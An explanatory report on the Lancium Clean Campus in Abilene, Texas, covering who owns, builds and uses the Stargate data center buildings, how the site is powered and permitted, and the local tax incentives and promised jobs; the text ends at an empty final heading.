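# The Lancium Clean Campus in Abilene, Texas: How the Site Was Chosen, Powered, Subsidised and Built

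## What is the Lancium Clean Campus, and who owns, builds and uses it?

The Lancium Clean Campus is a data center site on the north side of Abilene, a city of about 125,000 people on Interstate 20 in West Texas. Lancium, an energy company from the Houston area, owns the campus and announced it in December 2021 as a 200-megawatt site, largely for bitcoin mining. It is now the first site of Stargate, the data center programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, with eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and these figures are the most power a site can draw at once.) Two more buildings, for Microsoft, are going up on adjoining land. Crusoe (2026), the company that builds the data centers, expects them to bring the total to about 2.1 gigawatts.

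News reports identify the site with whichever company the story is about. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, refers to "OpenAI's existing project", although the state's register of the buildings' owners and occupants does not list OpenAI. Nearly every such label is accurate about only one aspect of the site, such as who owns, builds or uses it.

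### Landlord, builder, tenant, customer

Lancium owns the campus's land and its substations, which connect the site to high-voltage lines and lower the voltage for use. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), a public body that uses local sales tax to attract employers, calls Lancium the campus's "owner and master developer". By March 2025 Lancium had finished a 200-megawatt substation there and was building a 1-gigawatt one. AEP Texas, the area's transmission utility, owns the high-voltage lines.

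Crusoe, a Denver company that became known for powering bitcoin miners with waste gas from oil wells, leases part of the land from Lancium and builds on it. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), Crusoe's law firm, describes the contract as a ground lease, under which the tenant puts up buildings on land the landlord still owns. In its July announcement of a second project with Lancium, Crusoe (2026) described how the companies divide the work: Lancium acquires the land, secures the grid connection and manages the energy, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center.

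Outside investors and lenders provided much of the money for the buildings. Crusoe set up a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two with Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investment firm (Crusoe, 2024). Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the Abilene project was financed with $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl.

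Oracle rents the finished buildings on a lease that Sacra gives as 15 years. It runs its cloud service in them and sells the computing to OpenAI. The *Crusoe* page on Baxtel, a data center directory, also describes Oracle as Crusoe's direct customer and OpenAI as Oracle's customer. The buildings stand on land that Crusoe leases from Lancium, so OpenAI is three contracts away from the land its name is usually attached to.

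*Data Centers in Texas*, the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' list of data centers registered for a tax exemption, is the best check on all this. It has a separate entry for each Abilene building. The table combines the list as it stood in early December 2026 with the companies' announcements.

| | Buildings 1 to 8 | Buildings 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | Lancium |
| Builder | Crusoe | Crusoe |
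| Registered owner | Companies named "Abilene DC", with a number; Lancium as well for building 1 | Abilene DC 9 and Abilene DC 10 |
| Registered occupant | Oracle | Abilene DC 9 and Abilene DC 10 |
| Registered operator | Oracle and Lancium | Lancium |
| User of the computing | OpenAI, through Oracle | Microsoft |

Crusoe's name does not appear in the register's Abilene entries, even as an operator, although Crusoe says it operates the data centers. Crusoe and its investors probably hold the buildings through the "Abilene DC" companies, since a joint venture of this kind normally puts each asset in its own company, but the register lists only the companies' names. On a tax form, "operator" may well include the company that runs the substations, which would explain why Lancium is listed as one.

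Microsoft's absence from the register probably means little, because buildings 9 and 10 were added in June 2026, about a year before the first of them is due to receive power, and listed occupants change. Building 1's entry took effect in May 2022, when the site was still a bitcoin project, and Oracle's registration number there ends in "OC3", which suggests two earlier occupants.

*Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, names Microsoft as "owner" of those two buildings and describes the site as "acquired by Microsoft". Epoch AI uses "owner" to mean whoever owns the chips. Crusoe wrote in July 2026 that the Microsoft buildings stand on land owned by Lancium. Lancium bought that land in 2025, after the original tract of more than 800 acres, according to Baxtel's *Lancium* page. Crusoe treats the Microsoft site as a separate campus, but the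 register lists the two buildings as numbers IX and X of the Lancium Abilene Clean Campus.

### Stargate

The Abilene campus is older than Stargate, the programme through which most people have heard of it. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, launched Stargate with President Trump at the White House in January 2025. They said they intended to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. Crusoe had broken ground in Abilene seven months earlier, so the project already had land, a grid connection and a tenant when it became part of Stargate. OpenAI has since extended its building programme to more than half a dozen other American sites. In March 2026 it said it had dropped plans to expand further in Abilene, which led to Microsoft becoming its neighbour there.

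### A power station in reverse

Lancium was founded in 2017, well before demand for AI computing took off. It aimed to move large electricity users to the places with the most wind and solar power, instead of moving the power to them. Lancium says it first wrote its software so that its data centers could sit at wind farms and use the excess power. Few businesses could operate that way. Ali Fenn, then Lancium's president, said in a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW that in 2018 the only suitable load was bitcoin mining. A bitcoin mine can go anywhere with electricity and an internet connection, and it can stop within seconds without disrupting service to customers.

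The second property turned out to be worth money because of how the Texas grid works. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and the wholesale power market for most of the state. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and ERCOT usually does this by instructing power plants to produce more or less. A controllable load resource is a large electricity user that accepts the same kind of instruction. Lancium (2021) compared such users to "large power stations in reverse".

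A bitcoin mine, for example, has a financial reason to switch off when power is expensive. In *Controllable Loads as a Resource*, Reimers uses a mining computer, the S19, with a break-even power price of $125 per megawatt-hour, the price at which the electricity costs as much as the coins it produces are worth. Suppose a 100-megawatt mine full of these machines buys power at $40 per megawatt-hour. It clears $85 on every megawatt-hour, or $8,500 an hour before its other costs. If the price jumps to $1,000 on a hot, windless evening, the mine would lose $87,500 an hour by running, so it switches off and leaves that power available to other users.

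Any miner with a price feed can do that. A controllable load resource also follows a demand target from ERCOT's dispatch system and can sell reserves, which means it is paid to stand ready to cut its demand at short notice. In another of Reimers' examples, the grid's frequency drops from its normal 60 hertz to 59.84, a sign that supply is falling short, and Lancium's software powers down more than 12,000 mining machines within seconds.

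In June 2020 Lancium qualified the first data center in ERCOT's history as a controllable load resource. It also took out many patents on the methods and defended them. That advantage narrowed in April 2025, when ERCOT signed a free, permanent licence to the patents that relate to controllable loads in its region, with the right to sublicense them (ERCOT, 2025).

AI data centers fit the original idea less well. Idling a mining computer for an evening loses very little, whereas Lancium (2025), in slides from May of that year, valued each Abilene building at $6 billion and promised tenants power around the clock. AI training also makes a data center's demand swing suddenly, and Lancium warns in the slides that swings acceptable at 200 megawatts are not acceptable at 1 gigawatt. Smoothing the load so that it does not disturb the grid now takes priority over helping the grid by switching off.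 Lancium is still pursuing flexible demand, and said in August 2026 that it would use Nvidia software to adjust the consumption of its AI campuses to the state of the grid.

### What Lancium sells

Lancium's main product today is permission to use a lot of electricity in one place. A large new site in the ERCOT region needs interconnection approval, which the transmission utility and ERCOT give by confirming that the lines can carry the load and then agreeing to let the site draw a stated amount of power. AEP Texas and ERCOT had approved the full 1,200 megawatts for Abilene by March 2025, according to Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation the company filed with the state's utility commission.

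In Abilene, at least, Lancium sought such approvals before it had a tenant for all the power. It looks for a spot on the transmission system with cheap generation nearby, buys the land, negotiates local tax abatements, obtains permits and signs the grid connection agreements. Then it offers data center companies a long contract at a single price per megawatt of reserved capacity. The fee is "take or pay", so a tenant that reserves 100 megawatts and draws only 60 still owes the fee on 100. The fee covers Lancium's services as well as its equipment, because an approval gives a site the right to draw power, but someone still has to buy the electricity. Lancium can act as the retailer and deal with ERCOT's market on the tenant's behalf. Its slides do not specify whether Crusoe or Oracle pays the fee in Abilene, or how much it is.

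The arrangement appeals to Lancium because its income does not depend on how busy the chips are. Tenants accept the terms because approvals for large grid connections are hard to get. In its filing, Lancium wrote that requests to connect large new users in the ERCOT region were outpacing approvals by more than 1,300 percent. Lancium was arguing for new high-voltage lines that would serve its own sites, so it had an interest in describing the existing grid as full, and a request for power does not commit anyone to build. But the figures came from ERCOT's queue, and even if many of the requests were speculative, an approved gigawatt would still be scarce.

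### The other campuses

Abilene was Lancium's second Clean Campus. The first was at Fort Stockton, also in West Texas, where Lancium broke ground in September 2021 on a bitcoin data center that it planned to bring to 325 megawatts by the end of 2022. The first building, of 100,000 square feet, came online that year and qualified as a controllable load resource in November, according to Baxtel's *Lancium* page on the site. Sphere 3D, a bitcoin mining company, kept machines in it until November 2024. Lancium's map of May 2025 shows five West Texas sites, at Abilene, Childress, Turkey, Shamrock and Junction, but not Fort Stockton. The five sites were to reach a total of 6.1 gigawatts, and Lancium had approvals for 3.2 at that point.

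The Childress project is the most similar to Abilene. In July 2026 Crusoe and Lancium announced a 1-gigawatt data center there, on 270 acres that Lancium owns. They would divide the work as they did in Abilene, and the user would be a large technology company that they did not name. Construction was to begin in the third quarter.

Lancium's investors have changed as it has grown. In 2021 it raised $150 million in a round led by Hanwha Solutions, a South Korean company, according to EnergyCapital HTX's *Woodlands-based Lancium teams up on West Texas data center campus*. In 2025 it arranged $600 million of debt. By August 2026 it was a portfolio company of the investment firm Blackstone, and Nvidia had bought a stake, according to *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026), a notice from Lancium's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The Information, citing three people familiar with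 the deal, reported that Nvidia was investing $2 billion for roughly 20 percent and would invest another $1 billion as Lancium secures more power.

Lancium's announcement, reproduced in BIC Magazine's *NVIDIA and Lancium team up to power 15 GW of AI factories*, claimed 4 gigawatts of leased capacity and a development pipeline of more than 15 gigawatts. The leased capacity is under contract with tenants, but much of the pipeline still depends on grid connections that Lancium does not yet have. Nvidia's extra $1 billion reportedly depends on those connections too.

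## Why did Lancium choose Abilene, and how is the site supplied with 1.2 gigawatts?

Lancium explained why it chose Abilene in December 2021, when it still expected bitcoin miners to be the main customers. In the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), Michael McNamara, Lancium's co-founder and chief executive, cited the location, the nearby wind and solar generation, the workforce and the room to grow. Lancium was still negotiating terms with the city and the county, so some of these reasons were courtesy. The workforce, for example, cannot have mattered much to a project that promised 57 full-time jobs. The room to grow did matter, because the first phase was only 200 megawatts and the announcement already put the site's eventual capacity at more than a gigawatt, three years before Stargate.

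Once AI companies had begun looking for sites, McNamara put more weight on the rules of the Texas market. He told S&P Global that ERCOT's competitive market was "key" to Lancium's decision to develop in Texas. He contrasted it with a nearby state where a single regulated utility would have had to expand to serve the data centers. That utility expected its rate base, the investment it recovers from customers with a return, to grow from $9 billion to $90 billion. The state's governor worried that retail rates would rise tenfold if the data centers never came. In the ERCOT region, Lancium can file its own requests to connect data centers and power plants, and do the technical studies itself. These advantages apply equally to many Texas towns other than Abilene.

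### The land

The campus entrance is off Old Anson Road, about two miles north of Interstate 20, and Lancium's site plan shows Spinks Road running beside the buildings. The 2021 plan covered about 800 acres, which Abilene had not yet annexed. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the environmental news outlet Floodlight, puts the campus at 1,100 acres. Lancium added land in 2025, which probably explains the difference of roughly 300 acres, though only the county's deeds or appraisal records would confirm how much it added.

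The first eight buildings, at 440,000 square feet each, would cover only about 80 acres of the site if built on a single level. That leaves room for substations, turbines, a stormwater pond and expansion.

### Wind, wires and the price of power

Nearby wind farms reduce the power costs of a data center on the grid only if they lower the market price in its area. In West Texas, whether they do has depended on the transmission lines.

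Developers built wind farms in West Texas faster than utilities built transmission lines to the big cities further east. On windy days the lines could not carry all the wind power. Texas responded with the Competitive Renewable Energy Zone lines, a high-voltage network from the windy areas to the cities. The utilities finished it in December 2013.

According to Lancium's March 2025 filing with the state's utility commission, prices in the west fell to as low as $21 per megawatt-hour after the trapped power could leave, because so much new wind generation joined the grid. The ability to export power might otherwise have raised prices there. Wind farms burn no fuel, so they can sell at almost any price and, in windy hours, push more expensive plants out of the market. Natural gas also became cheaper after 2014, which probably accounts for part of the fall.

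Demand in the west then caught up. It roughly tripled from 2012 to 2025, growing by about 9 percent a year, and prices rose again, including in Abilene. Lancium forecast about $65 per megawatt-hour for the following five years, or nearly $80 including delivery charges.

The forecast was part of Lancium's case for new lines and power plants. Lancium compared its delivered price of $79 with the lifetime cost of power from new plants: $27 for wind, $29 for solar and $45 for efficient gas. The comparison makes the new plants look cheaper than they are, because the $79 includes delivery and their costs do not. Wind and solar alone also cannot run a data center through a still night.

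A campus that draws 1,200 megawatts all year uses about 10.5 million megawatt-hours (1,200 × 8,760 hours). At $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $840 million a year, and each $10 change in the price changes the annual bill by about $105 million.

An AI company has far more money than that tied up in its buildings and chips. At Lancium's figure of $6 billion each, the eight buildings are worth $48 billion, and a year's electricity costs less than 2 percent of that. A tenant therefore loses more from a late connection than from an expensive one. Lancium made the same point in its filing, describing data center companies as willing to pay for speed and scale.

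### The grid connection and the gas plant

Two substations connect the campus to the grid. According to *Abilene Data Center Development*, by the contractor Mortenson, the first is a 200-megawatt, 138-kilovolt substation that Mortenson began in May 2022 and expanded in 2024. A span of only 300 feet links it to AEP's Abilene Northwest transmission line. That line probably explains the choice of this tract better than anything in the 2021 announcement.

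The second substation covers 12.5 acres and handles 1 gigawatt at 345 kilovolts. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a line at 345 kilovolts needs 40 percent of the current it would need at 138 kilovolts to carry the same power. Heat loss in a given wire is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to 16 percent of what it would be at 138 kilovolts. Together the substations can deliver the 1,200 megawatts that AEP and ERCOT approved.

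The gas plant adds 360 megawatts of capacity from ten turbines, half of them from GE Vernova and half from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy analytics firm Cleanview, uses satellite images to date the construction from December 2024 to January 2026.

Lancium includes the plant in its drawings of the campus, but the people responsible for it work for Crusoe. Meszaros (2025) notified the state in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* that Abilene DC 1 had transferred the plant to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association in June 2025. The association's contacts on the forms have Crusoe email addresses. The state's draft permit also lists Crusoe's Denver address for Abilene DC 1, which supports the idea that Crusoe is behind the numbered companies in the Comptroller's register.

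| Source of power | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First substation | 200 MW, 138 kV | Built |
| Second substation | 1,000 MW, 345 kV | Built |
| Gas turbines | 10 turbines, 360 MW | Built |
| More gas turbines | 41 turbines | Crusoe applied for a permit; no decision when Floodlight reported in 2026 |
| Battery | 1,000 MW, 4,000 MWh | Planned in 2025; no evidence of construction |
| Solar farm | 1,000 MW | Planned in 2025; no evidence of construction |

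Lancium wrote in March 2025 that it was building solar and storage on site. Its slides from May 2025 describe a planned battery that would hold 4,000 megawatt-hours, enough to deliver 1,000 megawatts for four hours. Cleanview's profile, which includes satellite images from April 2026, covers only the grid connection and the gas turbines.

The slides describe a substation "ready for" 1,000 megawatts of solar, which is a much smaller commitment than building a solar farm. Solar farms usually need at least five acres per megawatt, so a 1,000-megawatt farm would take 5,000 acres or more, several times the size of the campus. If it averaged a quarter of its rated output, it would generate about 2.2 million megawatt-hours a year, a fifth of what the full campus could use.

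The 41 extra turbines would make the gas plant much larger. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists a second unit of 1,398 megawatts, planned for 2027. The site is growing to 2.1 gigawatts but has grid approval for only 1.2 gigawatts, so some of the new gas power is probably for the Microsoft buildings.

### How clean is the Clean Campus?

In 2021 Lancium and the local authorities announced a campus powered by renewable energy. Being near wind farms does not mean the campus runs on wind power, because every plant on the grid feeds the same network and nobody can send a wind farm's output to one particular building. Wind and solar supply much of the ERCOT region's power on a windy spring afternoon, but on a still summer night most of it comes from other plants, largely gas. An AI data center draws about the same amount of power at both times.

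Lancium's better argument is that new demand near wind farms uses power that the transmission lines could not have carried elsewhere. This argument suited bitcoin mines, which could stop when the wind dropped. A data center that runs around the clock also uses some surplus wind power, but when there is no surplus, it adds to the demand that gas plants have to meet.

A tenant can also sign contracts that pay for new wind or solar farms. According to Lancium's slides, the customer sets a target for carbon-free energy, which Lancium then has to deliver. The slides give no target for Abilene. Crusoe's reply, quoted by Cleanview, is that the direct connection to ERCOT's grid allows it to "primarily draw from the region's robust and growing supply of renewable energy," but this does not commit Crusoe to any share of renewable power.

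The gas plant is harder to reconcile with the name "Clean Campus". Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup, but its consultants had earlier told the state that they would provide "primary and backup power", according to the permit application quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. Lancium's slides, which cover its sites in general, describe gas as a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready, and as either backup or a permanent supply afterwards. Cleanview infers that the Abilene turbines may at first have been the main source of power for some of the AI training.

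The permits allow the plant to run far more than backup use would require. According to Floodlight, the ten turbines and 62 diesel generators may emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, as well as 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants. The turbines would generate about 3.2 million megawatt-hours if they ran at full power all year. The greenhouse gas limit works out to about half a ton per megawatt-hour of that output, roughly what simple gas turbines emit, so the plant could run almost continuously without exceeding it.

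The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a later request to let each of the five GE turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year and natural gas for the remaining hours.

There is little evidence of how much the turbines are actually used. Floodlight's thermal camera recorded one of the ten running in late March 2026. It could have been running for a test, because of a repair elsewhere on the site, or as part of the regular supply, and only the plant's operating hours would show which.

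How the developers obtained the permits is also in dispute. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* lists the turbines under a standard permit for generating units in West Texas. The diesel generators have a "permit by rule", which regulators normally use for small sources such as dry cleaners. Neither type requires an environmental study, public notice or a comment period. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the plant, told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction had begun.

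Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, argued that the first ten turbines and the later 41 should have been in one application and received a full review. The state commission replied that it only issues permits that comply with state and federal rules. Much depends on whether the developers had the larger plant in mind when they applied for the smaller one. Crusoe ordered ten GE turbines in December 2024, twice as many as the first plant uses, and 19 more in June 2025. These orders suggest early plans for expansion, but Crusoe did not specify where it would put the turbines.

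The larger plant does face a full review. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's summary of its application lists proposed emissions of 760 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. That is about ten times the amount in the request for the five GE turbines.

### Why AI training is hard on the grid

Thousands of chips work together to train a large AI model. They compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so their total power draw rises and falls with each cycle. The thousands of machines in a bitcoin mine work independently, so their total demand is steady unless someone switches them off.

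Lancium planned to smooth out these swings because, at this scale, they can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency. One of its measures of success was receiving no calls from the transmission utility or ERCOT.

Faults are the other problem. When lightning hits a power line, the voltage in the area can sag for a fraction of a second. A data center's protective equipment may react by disconnecting it from the grid and switching to backup power. If 1,000 megawatts of demand vanish at once, the power plants are suddenly producing too much and the grid's frequency jumps. A 200-megawatt bitcoin mine can disconnect in the same way, but that removes only a fifth as much demand.

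Lancium wanted the data center to keep drawing constant power through a voltage sag, an ability called voltage ride-through that it considered essential for data centers larger than a gigawatt. ERCOT had not yet settled on a standard for this in May 2025, so Lancium worked from general engineering standards and earlier proposals.

A large battery can help with both problems because it can absorb power when the chips pause and release it when they start again. The planned 1,000-megawatt battery would therefore smooth the swings in demand as well as cover blackouts. Without it, that smoothing has to come from the turbines, smaller batteries, or equipment and software inside the buildings.

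### "Sold out"

Lancium told the utility commission in March 2025 that the transmission system was "sold out". It said most large new users could connect only after a utility had built new lines for them, so a site that already had approval could offer a tenant power years earlier.

"Sold out" was an exaggeration, because in January 2026 ERCOT approved another 830 megawatts for Helios, a former bitcoin mine that AEP Texas also serves (Harper, 2026, *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy's Helios site*). But Helios already had a large grid connection, so its approval is weak evidence of a new site's chances.

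Lancium wanted Texas to build about 1,000 miles of 765-kilovolt lines in the Panhandle, in the north of the state, to supply 24 gigawatts of data centers. Its consultants put the cost at $8.7 billion. They calculated that other customers' transmission rates would fall slightly if all 24 gigawatts arrived and rise slightly if only 12 did, breaking even at 18. Those customers would therefore bear some of the risk that the data centers would not come.

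In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the utility commission to make data centers pay the full cost of their electric infrastructure, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans From Data Center* (2026). On August 3, he ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process, and no project could move forward until it was complete, according to the office's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT expected the audit to take several months, according to *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn. During the freeze, only sites that already had approval could offer a new tenant grid power.

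In mid-August Lancium, Amazon and the data center company Cipher Digital committed to comply with Abbott's standards, according to the Waco Tribune-Herald's *Abbott announces data center standards compliance* (2026). Abbott said in a release carried by the Waco Tribune-Herald (2026) that the standards require data centers to protect the grid, conserve water, respect their neighbors and pay their own way. The Eagle (2026) reported that companies must also disclose who owns and controls each project, which is especially relevant to the Abilene campus because its buildings belong to numbered companies.

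The pledge is weak evidence of any change in Abilene. At least 43 companies publicly backed the audit when little was known about what it would involve, according to The Texas Tribune. The audit covers projects still seeking a connection, so it probably excludes the 1,200 megawatts that AEP and ERCOT had already approved. Lancium's future sites still need approval, which gave the company a strong reason to cooperate.

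## What did the city, the county and the development corporation give, and what were they promised?

The Development Corporation of Abilene (DCOA) promised Lancium $2.5 million in cash for the campus. The city of Abilene and Taylor County agreed not to tax part of the campus's value for a number of years. This tax break is worth far more than the cash but is harder to estimate.

### The $2.5 million incentive

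The DCOA offered the cash through a performance agreement, a contract that pays a company once it meets stated conditions. In the 2021 agreement, known as Project Artemis, Lancium committed to build a 100,000-square-foot facility and spend at least $52.35 million on it. The incentive was 4.8 percent of that minimum.

By the DCOA's standards, this was a small payment for the size of the investment. In May 2025 its board approved up to $3.5 million for a $25 million expansion called Project Surf, or 14 percent of the investment, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *DCOA Board Meeting General Session Packet* (2025). The two deals were similar per job, at about $44,000 for each of the 57 jobs Lancium had promised and $41,000 for each of Project Surf's 85.

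In January 2024 the DCOA's board had an amended agreement with Lancium on its agenda, after a closed session with its lawyer (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024). In June the DCOA, the city and the county announced that they had all amended their agreements with Lancium, but the DCOA published no terms with the announcement.

The next amendment is much better documented. On March 4, 2025, the board passed Resolution DCOA-2025.09, which allowed the DCOA to pay the full $2.5 million immediately. By then the campus had a 998,000-square-foot facility, almost 10 times the promised size. It had cost more than $900 million, over 17 times the promised spending, so the incentive was less than 0.3 percent of the cost. In its minutes, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) credits Lancium with having "caused the development" of the facility, which Crusoe built.

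The board also changed the agreement so that Lancium could complete its obligations at once. This suggests that Lancium still had obligations under the old terms, perhaps to hire people or operate for a set period, but the minutes do not list them. The board's other stated aim was to "facilitate additional development". The $2.5 million can hardly have done that, since it would buy about one day's electricity for the full campus at the power price Lancium forecast in 2025.

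The Development Corporation of Abilene's *DCOA Board Meeting General Session Packet* (2025) for November includes a financial table for September 30, 2025, almost seven months after the vote, that lists no payments to Lancium and the whole $2.5 million still in reserve. Lancium's commitment was much smaller than the $30 million the same table lists for Great Lakes Cheese, a food manufacturer.

### How a Texas tax abatement works

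According to the Texas Comptroller's *What Is a Tax Abatement?*, Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code allows a city or county to exempt all or part of the increase in a property's value from its own tax for up to 10 years. The city still collects the tax it was already receiving on the bare land.

A local government first holds a public hearing and adopts guidelines for tax abatements. The guidelines last two years, according to the Texas Comptroller, and Texas law leaves officials free to accept or refuse any particular project. The city or county then designates a reinvestment zone, where it will offer abatements, and signs an agreement with the owner. The agreement must let the local government recover the lost tax if the owner fails to make the promised improvements.

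A county can exempt the land and buildings, the equipment in them, or both, according to the statute as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The choice matters for an AI data center because the chips can cost more than the building.

School districts have not been able to sign Chapter 312 abatements since 2001. School taxes are usually the largest part of a Texas property tax bill, so an 85 percent abatement from the city reduces the total bill by much less than 85 percent. Local schools do not keep all of the added tax revenue, because Texas cuts state aid to a district as its tax base grows.

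### Annexation

A Texas city can tax only property inside its limits, and in December 2021 the annexation of Lancium's site into Abilene was still pending. Lancium then brought more than 800 acres into the city, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024). If the land had stayed outside the city limits, the county and the schools could have taxed the campus, but the city would have collected no property tax from it.

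Lancium had some bargaining power because in 2019 Texas largely ended annexation without the owner's consent. The city needed Lancium to agree to annexation, and so to a tax it did not yet owe. An abatement reduced that tax. Lancium may also have wanted city water, sewers and fire protection, as owners often do.

### The city and county agreements

Taylor County and the city approved the project in December 2021 and amended their agreements in June 2024. In February 2025 the city council approved an 85 percent abatement. In return, the developers had to invest at least $2.4 billion, with a target of $3.5 billion, and create 357 jobs paying at least $57,600 a year.

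The $2.4 billion minimum equals what Lancium and its customers said in 2021 they would invest over 20 years. Three months after the council's vote, the DCOA was advertising an investment of $47 billion. The developers could meet the minimum with about 5 percent of that, so they are more likely to miss the jobs requirement than the investment one.

On August 28, 2025, the council voted on a package of 14 abatement agreements. *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting, names the developer as "Landseum". This is evidently Lancium, since the agreements cover buildings 1 to 8 and remove them from an existing abatement. The agreements did not change the abatement percentage, job numbers, required investment or duration.

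The package gave the buildings separate agreements. It also made clear that a tenant, or a company that takes over an agreement, would not be penalized for a default by the developer. Both changes probably made the buildings easier to finance, because a lender to one building would have less reason to worry about problems at another. They also mean that the city cannot pursue Oracle if the developer breaks a promise.

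Each agreement lasts 10 years, and they come in pairs. The summary lists two for "Building 112", probably a mishearing of "buildings 1 and 2", and two for buildings 3 through 8. This matches the total of 14 if buildings 1 and 2 share a pair and each of the other six has its own. One agreement in each pair may cover the building and the other the equipment, which would make sense if the building and equipment have different owners. If the two agreements instead run one after the other, the city would give up tax for 20 years. The 10-year limit in state law makes the first explanation more likely, but confirming it would require reading the agreements.

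The documents ran to 305 pages. A resident, Tammy Fogel, told the council that this was hard for citizens to digest, especially late in the morning after a long wait, according to *Abilene City Council Holds Public Hearing on Energy Agreements and Community Concerns* (2025), an AI-written summary. The council combined what could have been 14 hearings into one and approved the package unanimously.

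Much less is public about the county's terms. The joint announcements of 2021, 2024 and 2025 confirm that Taylor County approved the project and its expansion, but they don't give the percentage or length of the county's abatement.

### What an 85 percent abatement costs

At a hypothetical city tax rate of 75 cents per $100 of value, the owner of a building with $1 billion of taxable value would normally owe $7.5 million a year. An 85 percent abatement would reduce the taxable value to $150 million and the bill to $1.125 million, so the city would forgo $6.375 million a year. The council sets the actual rate each year, and each extra cent would add $100,000 to the full bill and $15,000 to the reduced one.

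Whatever the rate, the developers save $5.67 in city tax for every dollar they pay (85 ÷ 15).

AI chips worth $1 billion when new may be worth very little 10 years later. If the abatement covers equipment, the city could collect 15 percent of the normal tax while the chips are valuable and the full tax only once they are nearly worthless. The city would collect more if the tenant bought new chips and the abatement did not cover them.

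### The promised revenue

*Project Radiance* (2025), a May fact sheet from the Development Corporation of Abilene, estimates that the eight buildings will bring the city $22.6 million a year in property tax for 20 years, and the county $18.0 million a year. The annual amounts equal 32 percent of the city's budgeted property tax revenue for 2025 and 25 percent of the county's. Over 20 years, they total $812 million.

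Property tax is only one of the city's sources of income. The council approved a total budget of $371.4 million in August 2025, according to *Abilene Council Approves 7.5% Budget Increase Amid Property Tax Debate* (2025), and the $22.6 million is about 6 percent of that.

The fact sheet mentions neither the abatement nor depreciation, but the estimate probably allows for both. At 75 cents per $100, revenue of $22.6 million requires about $3 billion of taxable value. To produce that, appraisers would have to value the $47 billion campus at 6 percent of its cost without an abatement, or at $20 billion with an 85 percent abatement. The second figure is a reasonable average for a site full of aging equipment. The DCOA may have counted only the buildings and not the chips, in which case revenue could be higher.

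Assuming a constant amount for 20 years is still a simplification, because revenue should jump when the abatements end and fall as equipment ages. It therefore depends heavily on whether Oracle or a later tenant keeps buying new chips. By March 2026, Crusoe (2026) was describing the same estimates as "up to" 32 percent and "up to" 25 percent, which turns the DCOA's expected figure into a maximum.

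It is too early to compare the estimate with actual property tax. Texas taxes property based on its January 1 value, and the first two buildings were still under construction at the start of 2025. The 2026 bills are not due until the end of January 2027.

Sales tax revenue has risen sooner. The DCOA's sales tax revenue fell by 4 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, to $14.9 million, then rose by 25 percent in 2025, to $18.7 million. The increase was larger than Lancium's incentive. The deposit for November 2025 was 49.1 percent above that of a year earlier, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). The corporation does not attribute the rise to the campus in its minutes, but thousands of construction workers and their suppliers are the most likely explanation. If so, part of the gain will disappear when construction ends.

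### The promised jobs

The number of permanent jobs has grown with the project, although much more slowly than the investment.

| Date | Investment | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021, announcement | $2.4 billion over 20 years | 57 |
| November 2024, announcement | $3.4 billion in the initial phase | 100 |
| February 2025, city abatement | At least $2.4 billion, with a target of $3.5 billion | 357 |
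| May 2025, DCOA fact sheet | $47 billion for eight buildings | 400 |

The 357 jobs appear to combine Lancium's original promise of 57 with a later promise of 300, or 50 for each of buildings 3 to 8. The DCOA expects at least 50 jobs per building, which for eight buildings gives the 400 on its fact sheet.

Lancium's figure is 30 technical staff per building, or 240 in total. This is compatible with the DCOA's figure, because a data center also employs guards, cleaners and maintenance workers. But to reach the 357 jobs in the city's agreement, the developers would need another 117 less technical jobs that still pay $57,600. Their compliance could therefore depend on whether a contractor's employees count toward the total.

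At the minimum wage in the agreement, 357 jobs would pay about $20.6 million a year. The DCOA's fact sheet gives a much larger figure from the economist Ray Perryman, $330.6 million a year in "gross product". Gross product is the value of what a place produces, including the return to the owners of the buildings and chips, most of whom do not live in Abilene, so it is a poor guide to how much better off residents will be. The fact sheet also puts the total economic impact at more than $4 billion over 20 years, but $330.6 million a year would come to $6.6 billion over that period. The two figures presumably measure different things, but the fact sheet does not explain the difference.

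### Was it worth it?

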